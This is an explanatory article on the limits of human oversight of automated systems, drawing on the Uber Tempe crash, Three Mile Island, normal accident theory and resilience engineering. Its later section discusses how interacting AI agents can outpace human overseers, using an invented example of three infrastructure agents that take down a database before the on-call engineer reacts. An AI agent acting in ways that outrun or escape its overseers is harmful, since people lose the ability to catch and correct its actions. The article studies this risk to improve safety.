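# Human operator intervention in AI-controlled systems and the limits of oversight

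## What an operator is asked to do when automation fails

Many automated systems run by themselves most of the time and depend on a person to step in when they fail. This person, the operator, is responsible for the running system and can change what it does. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff supervise reactors, clinicians check diagnostic software, and office workers approve or halt the actions of AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking several actions through software tools. Operators intervene when they correct, stop, override or take over from the automation. Oversight is the organised work of monitoring the system and intervening when needed.

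Relying on an operator to step in when automation fails assumes that someone who has only been watching can take over at short notice. Psychologists and engineers have doubted this for decades. Recordings from one fatal accident cover both the machine's processing and the direction of the operator's gaze, and they show where the assumption failed.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an experimental automated driving system. It was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (70 km/h) with one operator in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation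 Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives normally | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
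| 5.2 | Laser sensor (lidar) registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class alternates between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Class changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
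| 1.2 | Class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; software suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; software starts a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

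For 4.4 seconds, the sensors detected the woman but the software did not register an emergency. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that something was moving steadily across the road. The operator could not tell from the car that this was happening. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement, and no alert sounded while the classifications kept changing.

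When the software finally detected the emergency, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control, but no signal told the operator that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within its limit (7 m/s², about 0.7 g) could still prevent the collision. By then such braking could not prevent it, and the system was designed not to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

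The operator's phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its log recorded no interaction at that point. She had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Those seconds were the time budget, the interval between the first detectable sign of a failure and the last moment when action can prevent harm.

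Uber had removed several safeguards before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. The company then merged the jobs, saying a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements with its system active. The car missed her in 17 and struck her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. However, a British test centre, Thatcham Research, re-enacted the crash with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and that car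 also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

Operators are commonly blamed when automation fails, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. One operator's carelessness does not adequately explain the crash by itself. Uber seldom reviewed footage from its inward-facing cameras, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. The Tempe operator had completed that route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less because it has usually been right. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

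### Four steps that all have to succeed

To prevent an accident like this one, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and act before time runs out. The operator in Tempe failed at the first step, but the later steps would have been hard even for an attentive person. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn just ahead, so an operator who saw the woman might have thought it was slowing for her. Uber's rules also reserved intervention for imminent collisions, not classification errors, so the operator had to let doubtful moments pass and still recognize a real emergency.

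The chance that an intervention succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on condition that the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{understand} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{decide} \mid \text{notice, understand}) \times P(\text{act in time} \mid \text{notice, understand, decide})$$

If an operator completes each of the four steps 90% of the time, all four succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656 of cases, or about 66%. Perfecting one step raises the figure only to 73%. For the overall rate to reach 90%, every step has to succeed about 97.4% of the time. The overall rate can never exceed that of the least reliable step, so an operator who notices one failure in five will prevent at most one in five, however well trained they are in what to do next.

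The conditions in the formula matter because the steps share the same few seconds. An operator who notices the problem late has less time to act, which lowers the last factor however skilled they are. Where a safe default exists, such as pressing a stop button, an operator can shorten the chain by acting on a vague suspicion and working out the cause later, but an aircraft in flight has no such default.

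### Supervisory control and the language of loops

The Tempe operator was doing what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared it to managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy broke the role into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The same cycle applies in a power station, where the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening at once and depends on the computer for a summary.

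The best-known scale of how much a machine does alone has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. From levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrowing them to a single suggestion by level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the person less and less, until at level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

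A single rating doesn't show which parts of a job a machine does alone and which it leaves to the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In ordinary traffic, Uber's car was near the top of the scale on all four. But for the one second when the software suppressed braking, the operator had to do any emergency braking.

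Road regulators use another scale, from the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road continuously. At Level 3, the system drives, but the person must be ready to take over when prompted. Levels 4 and 5 don't rely on a person to take over. The NTSB judged that Uber's system was intended to operate at Level 4, but during testing the person in the driver's seat had to monitor it constantly, as at Level 2. An SAE level describes what engineers intend the finished system to do, so it can be a bad guide to the operator's workload during testing.

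Policy documents more often use the terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, place the boundary between the two roles between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. If the person does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, while one that is subject only to a veto continues. The Tempe operator was on the loop, so the car kept driving while she was inattentive, whereas a system that required her approval would have kept it stationary.

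One person can be asked to approve some of a vehicle's actions and only supervise others. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes but chooses its own route unless someone overrides it. The same car brakes in emergencies too fast for anyone to correct, so nobody supervises the braking in real time.

The phrases also have different meanings in different fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material. The user of an AI agent may now have all three jobs at once. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that readers learn little about who controls what when a human is described as in, on or beside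 a loop. That objection is fair when the phrases are used alone. When they are used with the gate and the switch, they at least establish what happens if the operator does nothing, though not whether the operator could do anything useful.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why operators struggle in this role is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary set of duties, chiefly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

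Citing laboratory experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Her deeper objection was that a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking its decisions. Nobody can verify such decisions step by step in real time. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and may have no sound basis even for that.

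Operators' manual skills fade without use, as does their ability to recall how the process behaves. They also need time to build a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Because the reason for taking over is usually a fault, an operator who is out of practice has to do a job that requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

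*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper that reports no experiment of its own. Some of the studies it cites are more favorable to automation than its title suggests. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Bainbridge accepted that automation helps when workload is high, and that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her practical advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. Manual shutdown is reasonable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator thinks. If failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide that and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. By that standard, Uber's reliance on an unalerted operator in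 the final second was a design error, regardless of who the operator was.

### Three aims of oversight

"Failure" has so far meant several different things, and an operator can be good at handling one and bad at another. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough by itself. They model oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, similar to the four steps above. Each intervention changes what the operator sees next.

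They distinguish three aims, in rising order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. The Tempe operator did this about 19 minutes before the crash, when she was driving manually three seconds after the car alerted her that the driving system was disengaging. The second aim is error detection, in which the system keeps running without signalling a problem and the person has to notice that it is wrong. This was her task at the moment of the crash. A company that measured only how quickly its operators answered alerts would have found no problem with her performance.

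The third aim, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is appropriate reliance. The operator corrects the machine's errors and accepts its sound decisions, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. An operator who catches errors but also overrides correct outputs introduces new errors. A radiologist who rejects every doubtful finding from a diagnostic program, for example, will catch its false alarms but also dismiss some real bleeds.

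Much of the work towards these aims happens away from the controls. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with individual cases, such as a radiologist correcting a single report. In systemic oversight, developers or managers study many cases and change the system. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Uber's inward-facing cameras made systemic oversight possible, but the company rarely used them. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for some systems, particularly those in which several AI models interact and produce behaviour that is hard to interpret.

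## Accidents from interacting faults: normal accident theory

Gaube and colleagues doubt that anyone can oversee some systems of interacting AI models in real time. The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a similar doubt about nuclear reactors more than forty years earlier. After writing a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, he developed normal accident theory in the article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). A normal accident, in his sense, happens when several faults interact in a way nobody foresaw, and he held that such accidents are inevitable in certain systems. If he was right, better training and closer attention cannot make the operators of those systems a dependable safeguard.

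### Three Mile Island

Water in a reactor of this type circulates in two separate loops. The primary loop runs through the core under high pressure and passes its heat to a secondary loop, where water boils and drives the turbine. A tank on the primary loop, the pressurizer, normally holds water below and steam above. The steam cushions the loop against shocks, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

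At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop of the plant's Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Nuclear fuel goes on giving off heat for days after the chain reaction stops, however, and the secondary loop was no longer carrying that heat away. Perrow counted four faults, and according to Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a detailed summary of his book, all four occurred within 13 seconds:

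| Fault | What the control room showed |
|---|---|
| Feed pumps stop, probably because a small water leak caused a false signal | Alarms; automatic shutdown of turbine and reactor |
| Valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier block the backup feed pumps | Backup pumps running; a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed the closed valves |
| Relief valve opens to release pressure, then sticks open | No direct reading of the valve's position |
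| Relief valve's light reports only that the command to close has gone out | Valve apparently closed |

The crew found the closed feed valves after eight minutes but took far longer to discover that the relief valve was open. Meanwhile, cooling water escaped through it, and the pressure fell so far that steam bubbles formed around the fuel. No gauge showed how much water covered the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the plant had no need for such a gauge because the vessel was always full in normal running. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer and assumed that water covered the core as long as that level was high.

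Emergency pumps were now forcing cold water into the primary loop, and the pressurizer was filling up. A full pressurizer has no steam cushion, so a shock from a starting pump or a closing valve can break a pipe. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, so they cut back the emergency water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate because of the low pressure. Both decisions would have made sense if the relief valve had been closed, but it was open, and they left the core without enough coolant. More than half of the core melted.

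The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant, a third of the total. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, had the insight that prevented a complete meltdown. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

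In Tempe, the operator had a few seconds and did not see the hazard in time. The crew at Three Mile Island noticed at once that something was wrong and had more than two hours to respond, but they misunderstood the problem. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed them for failing to follow procedure. Within days, the regulator, the NRC, spread the blame more widely, listing six human, design and mechanical failures in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Perrow pointed out that the event had also mystified Babcock & Wilcox's own experts at the site.

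### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow traced the crew's difficulty to two properties of the plant. The first, interactive complexity, is how far a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand. It rises when parts sit close together, share components or feed back into one another, and when operators must infer the state of the process from indirect readings. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first stage can show up in the second. On an assembly line, which Perrow called linear, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

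Tight coupling means there is no slack or delay between parts, so a change in one quickly affects others. Operators cannot delay or reorder the steps of a tightly coupled process, and they have only the spare parts and alternative routes that the designers provided. People in a loosely coupled system can improvise. A university, for example, can find a substitute for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.

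Perrow plotted industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes. One example from each quadrant shows how they combine:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly-line manufacturing | University |

Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity makes it harder for operators to understand what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them less time to act. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. Universities are complex and produce plenty of surprises, but slowly enough for people to sort them out. In a nuclear plant, which has both properties, operators need longer to work out what is wrong and have less time to do so.

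Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is inherent in the system, though he thought they were rare. He wrote in the book, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He believed that most accidents come from the failure of a single component and that somebody could have prevented them. He excluded even the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* from this category, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

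A rare event can still be almost certain to happen somewhere. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of 100 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a normal accident every year. The chance of at least one accident in 30 years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100 \times 30} \approx 0.95$$

The industry should expect an accident, but an operator who spent those 30 years at one plant would have only about a 3% chance of being there for one.

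### Safeguards and authority

Engineers add backups, buffers and alarms for the failures they can imagine, but they cannot check every combination. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of faults and about 166 million possible sets of three. Three of the four faults at Three Mile Island had happened before, and the crew could easily have handled any of the four alone. Training can cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations. An operator who faces a combination not covered in training usually mistakes it for something familiar and acts accordingly, which is why Perrow concluded that "operator intervention is often irrelevant" in a normal accident.

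More safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. One of the four faults at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) disputes much of Perrow's theory but accepts this point. It cites the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Backups can also lead people to take more risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that NASA launched *Challenger* in cold weather partly because it trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. The failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too.

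Giving operators more freedom to respond is also difficult because complexity and tight coupling require opposite forms of authority. Complexity requires local discretion, since only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures. Tight coupling requires central control because faults spread quickly, the response has to follow a fixed sequence, and only those at the top can see the whole system. Operators who improvise may upset another part of the plant, but they may run out of time if they wait for orders. Perrow found that organisations running risky systems usually leaned towards central control. He saw no clear solution except extensive redesign, with some loss of efficiency. He wanted society to redesign, scale back or abandon any system in which an accident could kill hundreds of people at once.

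### The warnings before the accident

Engineers at two organizations had foreseen the interaction that led to the Three Mile Island accident, although Perrow's account depends on its having been unforeseeable. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water when they saw the pressurizer filling, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox spent months pressing the company to warn other plants, but their memo stalled in the customer service division. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was considering buying a similar reactor, had described the same sequence in a report. The NRC received the report in November 1977, and Babcock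 & Wilcox had it eleven months before the accident.

Perrow, who told this story himself, argued that nobody can pick out the one warning that matters until afterwards. At the time, the NRC alone was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. An instruction would not have been enough either. Babcock & Wilcox's training department maintained that operators already had orders to keep the emergency water running when a reactor was losing coolant. But the crew could follow such an order only if they knew that coolant was escaping, and their instruments had led them to believe it was not.

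In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and *Challenger*, but organisations failed to act because of schedules, incentives and a reluctance to hear bad news. They reject the idea that such events are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. The Davis-Besse memo supports their argument about the reactor's builder, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received the memo. An accident that an organisation could have foreseen can therefore still take the operators on shift completely by surprise.

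### The reply from high reliability research

Some organisations work with dangerous technology for years and have few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers called them high reliability organisations. Their examples included two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. The researchers believed that the right organisation could prevent the accidents Perrow considered inevitable.

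As Leveson and colleagues summarise this research, such organisations give safety high priority, look for small failures before they grow, and trust the people who know the details of the work. In a crisis, front-line staff may have to invent a response or work around a foolish rule. The researchers thought a shared culture of reliability could let an organisation be centralised and decentralised at once, which would remove Perrow's dilemma about authority. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook also credits practitioners with blocking most of the failures that reach them.

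Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations lack the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it causes harm. The carriers also had slack, because researchers studied them in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft or cancel flying in bad weather. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini had written that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which rules out interactive complexity almost by definition. Perrow, too, used air traffic control as an example of a system that had become less tightly coupled.

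The reliability of these organisations is also open to question. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous business still operating would pass, since one can imagine a possible failure every second. They add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. They also cite a harder case, the space shuttle, which at any time had more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with unresolved problems and some 4,000 components of the most critical grades. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off its fuel tank and still did not fully understand why. NASA could not have waited for the near-complete technical knowledge that the high reliability researchers described.

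Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can often remove a hazard without adding anything, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They can also make a system safer with decoupling and interlocks. Designers do not have to predict every accident either, since lifeboats help no matter what caused the ship to sink.

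This is somewhat unfair to Perrow, who also recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs. He remarked in *Accidents, Normal* that almost all the systems that began in the dangerous quadrant had found ways to become more linear or more loosely coupled. The two sides actually disagree about how often a safer design can do the same job at a price its owner will accept, and the answer will differ from one design to the next. Both can agree that air traffic controllers are able to correct their mistakes because the design of the airspace gives them time.

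### Testing the theory

Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement, and he admitted in a footnote that his reasoning might be circular. He may have rated some industries as complex and tightly coupled because he already knew they had normal accidents, which he also called system accidents. Avoiding this would require stricter measures and data on systems he had not examined.

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident records and found a poor match. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the dangerous quadrant, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining and manufacturing rank lower, although mining has always been dangerous and many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow can answer that he predicted more system accidents, not more accidents of every kind, and that most mine accidents happen when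 a single component fails. But that answer works only if the two kinds can be told apart. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins complained that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined to make clear what the theory covers, and that it applies to very few accidents in any case. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he considered whether the theory fits the accident that inspired it.

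The most direct test comes from American oil refineries. Frederick Wolf estimated each refinery's complexity from its number of process units, pipes and control points. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), which covers 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997, also found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's reliability and the resources available to it, a factor he associated with coupling. These results favour Perrow, but a refinery with more units and pipes also has more places to leak, whether or not its faults interact, and a count of releases and fires cannot separate the two explanations.

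Sammarco tested whether complexity makes a system harder for its operator to follow. Thirty-two people used a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, and rated the complex one less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Of 15 measures of the software's structure, five correlated with these ratings. This supports one step in Perrow's argument, although opinions about a lighting simulator are very weak evidence about accidents.

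The claim that accidents are inevitable is much harder to test than the claim that plants with more complexity and tighter coupling have more accidents caused by interacting faults. Researchers can check the second claim by comparing plants, but any number of safe years is compatible with an accident happening eventually. In 1981, Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants in the next five years, but "near accident" is vague enough that people could dispute the count.

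### AI systems that meet both conditions

Hovy and two co-authors applied Perrow's framework to AI in 2023. They expected algorithms to become tightly coupled as they spread and began to interact directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who applies the theory to a particular deployment has to identify the interactions that matter, not just call the technology "complex".

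Many uses of AI do not meet both conditions. A program that marks possible bleeds on a scan handles one patient at a time, and the radiologist can usually look again before signing the report. Some serious harms from AI come from one bad design decision. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients in the United States spend less on care for comparable illnesses, the model underestimated their needs. In Perrow's terms, this is closer to a component failure than a normal accident.

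Uber's test car is harder to classify. It was tightly coupled, and two features of its software, the discarded position histories and the braking delay, combined badly. But Uber had chosen the delay and removed other safeguards, so Perrow would have had good reason to call the crash preventable.

AI agents that change the same infrastructure without waiting for approval fit the theory better. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) gives an invented example. At 2:17 a.m. a company's database slows down, and one agent responds by doubling its capacity. A second agent, responsible for costs, sees what looks like excess capacity and starts merging databases. A third sends more traffic through them. All three have acted before the engineer on call finishes reading the first alert, and by 2:19 the database layer is down. Each agent did its own job correctly, so testing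 each one alone would not have revealed the problem. Kroll and colleagues make this objection more generally to treating good benchmark scores as proof of safety.

Companies have a reason to accept this risk. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a blog post about software operations, invokes Ashby's law, which says that a controller must be more complex to handle a larger range of situations. An AI agent's complexity may let it deal with faults that would defeat a simpler program, but it also makes the whole system harder for people to reason about when the agent meets a fault it cannot handle. The security company DomainTools sees the same danger in network security. Its *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026) describes the centres that monitor corporate networks for attacks as already complex and tightly coupled, and argues that companies are now adding a second such system,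 made of agents, on top.

Experiments provide some evidence for the complexity, though not for the accidents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites research in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games. The groups developed shared conventions and collective biases that no agent had individually. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors spread faster among agents that are too close and too similar, and calls this "strong coupling". This is closer to a common-mode connection, where one shared part can fail in several places at once, than to Perrow's tight coupling, which concerns slack and delay. For example, if a company uses the same model to do a task and to check it, both agents may make the same mistake.

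Coupling is the easier of the two conditions for a company to change. In the database example, it could put a human in the loop by making the cost agent wait for the engineer's approval before merging anything. The engineer would then have time to find out what the other two agents had done. But the approval step would prevent the failure only if the engineer realised that the merger, reasonable by itself, was dangerous in combination with the other agents' changes.

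## How operators keep systems safe in ordinary work

Perrow based his theory on accidents, in which operators failed to prevent harm. Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people and organisations adapt to surprises to keep systems working safely, are just as interested in the far more numerous days without accidents. They believe operators' small adjustments are a large part of why no accident happens on those days. If they are right, a company that replaces its operators or restricts them to fixed procedures may unknowingly remove a safeguard.

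### Faults in every working system

Cook wrote his treatise, a list of eighteen short points, about patient safety, but he meant it to cover transport and power generation too. He argues that complex systems always contain faults, because removing them all would cost too much and it is hard to tell before an accident which ones matter. A hospital or an airline is therefore always partly broken, and keeps running because it has backups and staff who make it work despite the faults.

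Operators keep systems safe by adjusting their work as conditions change. They shield vulnerable parts of the system, move scarce resources to where they expect demand, keep a way to retreat, and look for early signs of trouble so that they can cut back in time. They usually choose a familiar routine but occasionally have to invent a response. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quotes airline pilots describing such habits. One looked at the fuel more carefully than usual on an August flight to Miami because of thunderstorms. Another learned early that a passenger was ill by listening in on the cabin crew's calls.

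Operators also have to get flights out and patients treated. Cook writes that organisations are often deliberately vague about how much risk they will accept to maintain output, which leaves the decision to whoever is doing the work. Each decision is a gamble, and when one goes badly, investigators already know the outcome, so the warning signs look more obvious to them than they did to the operators at the time. Cook considers this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents. He adds that people rarely notice that the successful decisions were gambles too.

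Airlines generally tell pilots to break off an approach and climb away if it is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is not at the right speed and rate of descent by a set height. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which the FAA and the aviation industry set up jointly, looked at records from trained observers who sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Pilots broke off only 3% of unstable approaches and landed safely from the other 97%, usually with every measurement within limits. If one of those aircraft had run off the runway, investigators would probably have called the decision to continue a violation. Breaking off also carried risk, since 98% of the crews who did so exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

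### Surprise and success

David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, focuses on events that nobody planned for. In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), he argues that every system can handle only a certain range of disturbances and will eventually meet one outside it. A brittle system then collapses suddenly, while one with "graceful extensibility" can extend its range because someone with spare capacity steps in before those already responding run out of theirs.

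United Airlines Flight 232 is a famous example. In July 1989, the tail engine of this DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. A senior pilot travelling as a passenger joined the crew. They found they could steer roughly by giving one wing engine more power than the other, and they brought the aircraft down at the airport in Sioux City, Iowa. It broke up on landing and 111 people died, but 185 survived. The NTSB later had other DC-10 pilots try the approach in a simulator. It concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway, and that airlines could not train pilots for the manoeuvre.

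Erik Hollnagel turned this interest in adaptation into a research programme. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he uses "Safety-I" for the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, and "Safety-II" for the aim of having as many as possible go right. Safety-I investigators study accidents and try to stop people from departing from the rules. Hollnagel objects that people also depart from the rules when work goes well, because written procedures never quite fit the situation, so a company that suppresses all variation may suppress what keeps it safe. He wants researchers to study ordinary successful work and ask how well people anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. Studying ordinary work also has a practical advantage, because an industry has fewer accidents to learn from as it becomes safer.

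### How often crews handle malfunctions

Cook says that designed safety features block most developing failures and that operators usually block the rest. This is a narrower claim about operators than people sometimes attribute to him. Suppose that 100 failures begin, the design stops 95, and operators stop four of the remaining five. The operators have then blocked 80% of the failures that reached them but only 4% of the total. Cook offers no data for either part of the claim.

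According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, observers recorded a malfunction that the crew had to manage on 20% of normal flights. Bad weather was a factor on almost 60%, and only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer. Malfunctions also occurred in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, but in only 15% of the accidents. The group regarded those incidents as successful rescues. It may have been inclined to think well of pilots, because Woods and Sarter were both members and a pilots' union provided one of the three chairs, although the regulator and the airlines provided the other two.

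At that rate, a million flights would include about 200,000 with a malfunction, whereas fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. Crews clearly deal with faults all the time, but this does not show that they prevent an accident each time. The group counted as a threat anything that could complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margin, and many such faults would have caused no harm if the crew had ignored them. The comparison between incidents and accidents is also weak. The accident sample contained only 26 cases, so 15% is about four accidents. In addition, an event is classed as an incident rather than an accident partly because it ended well.

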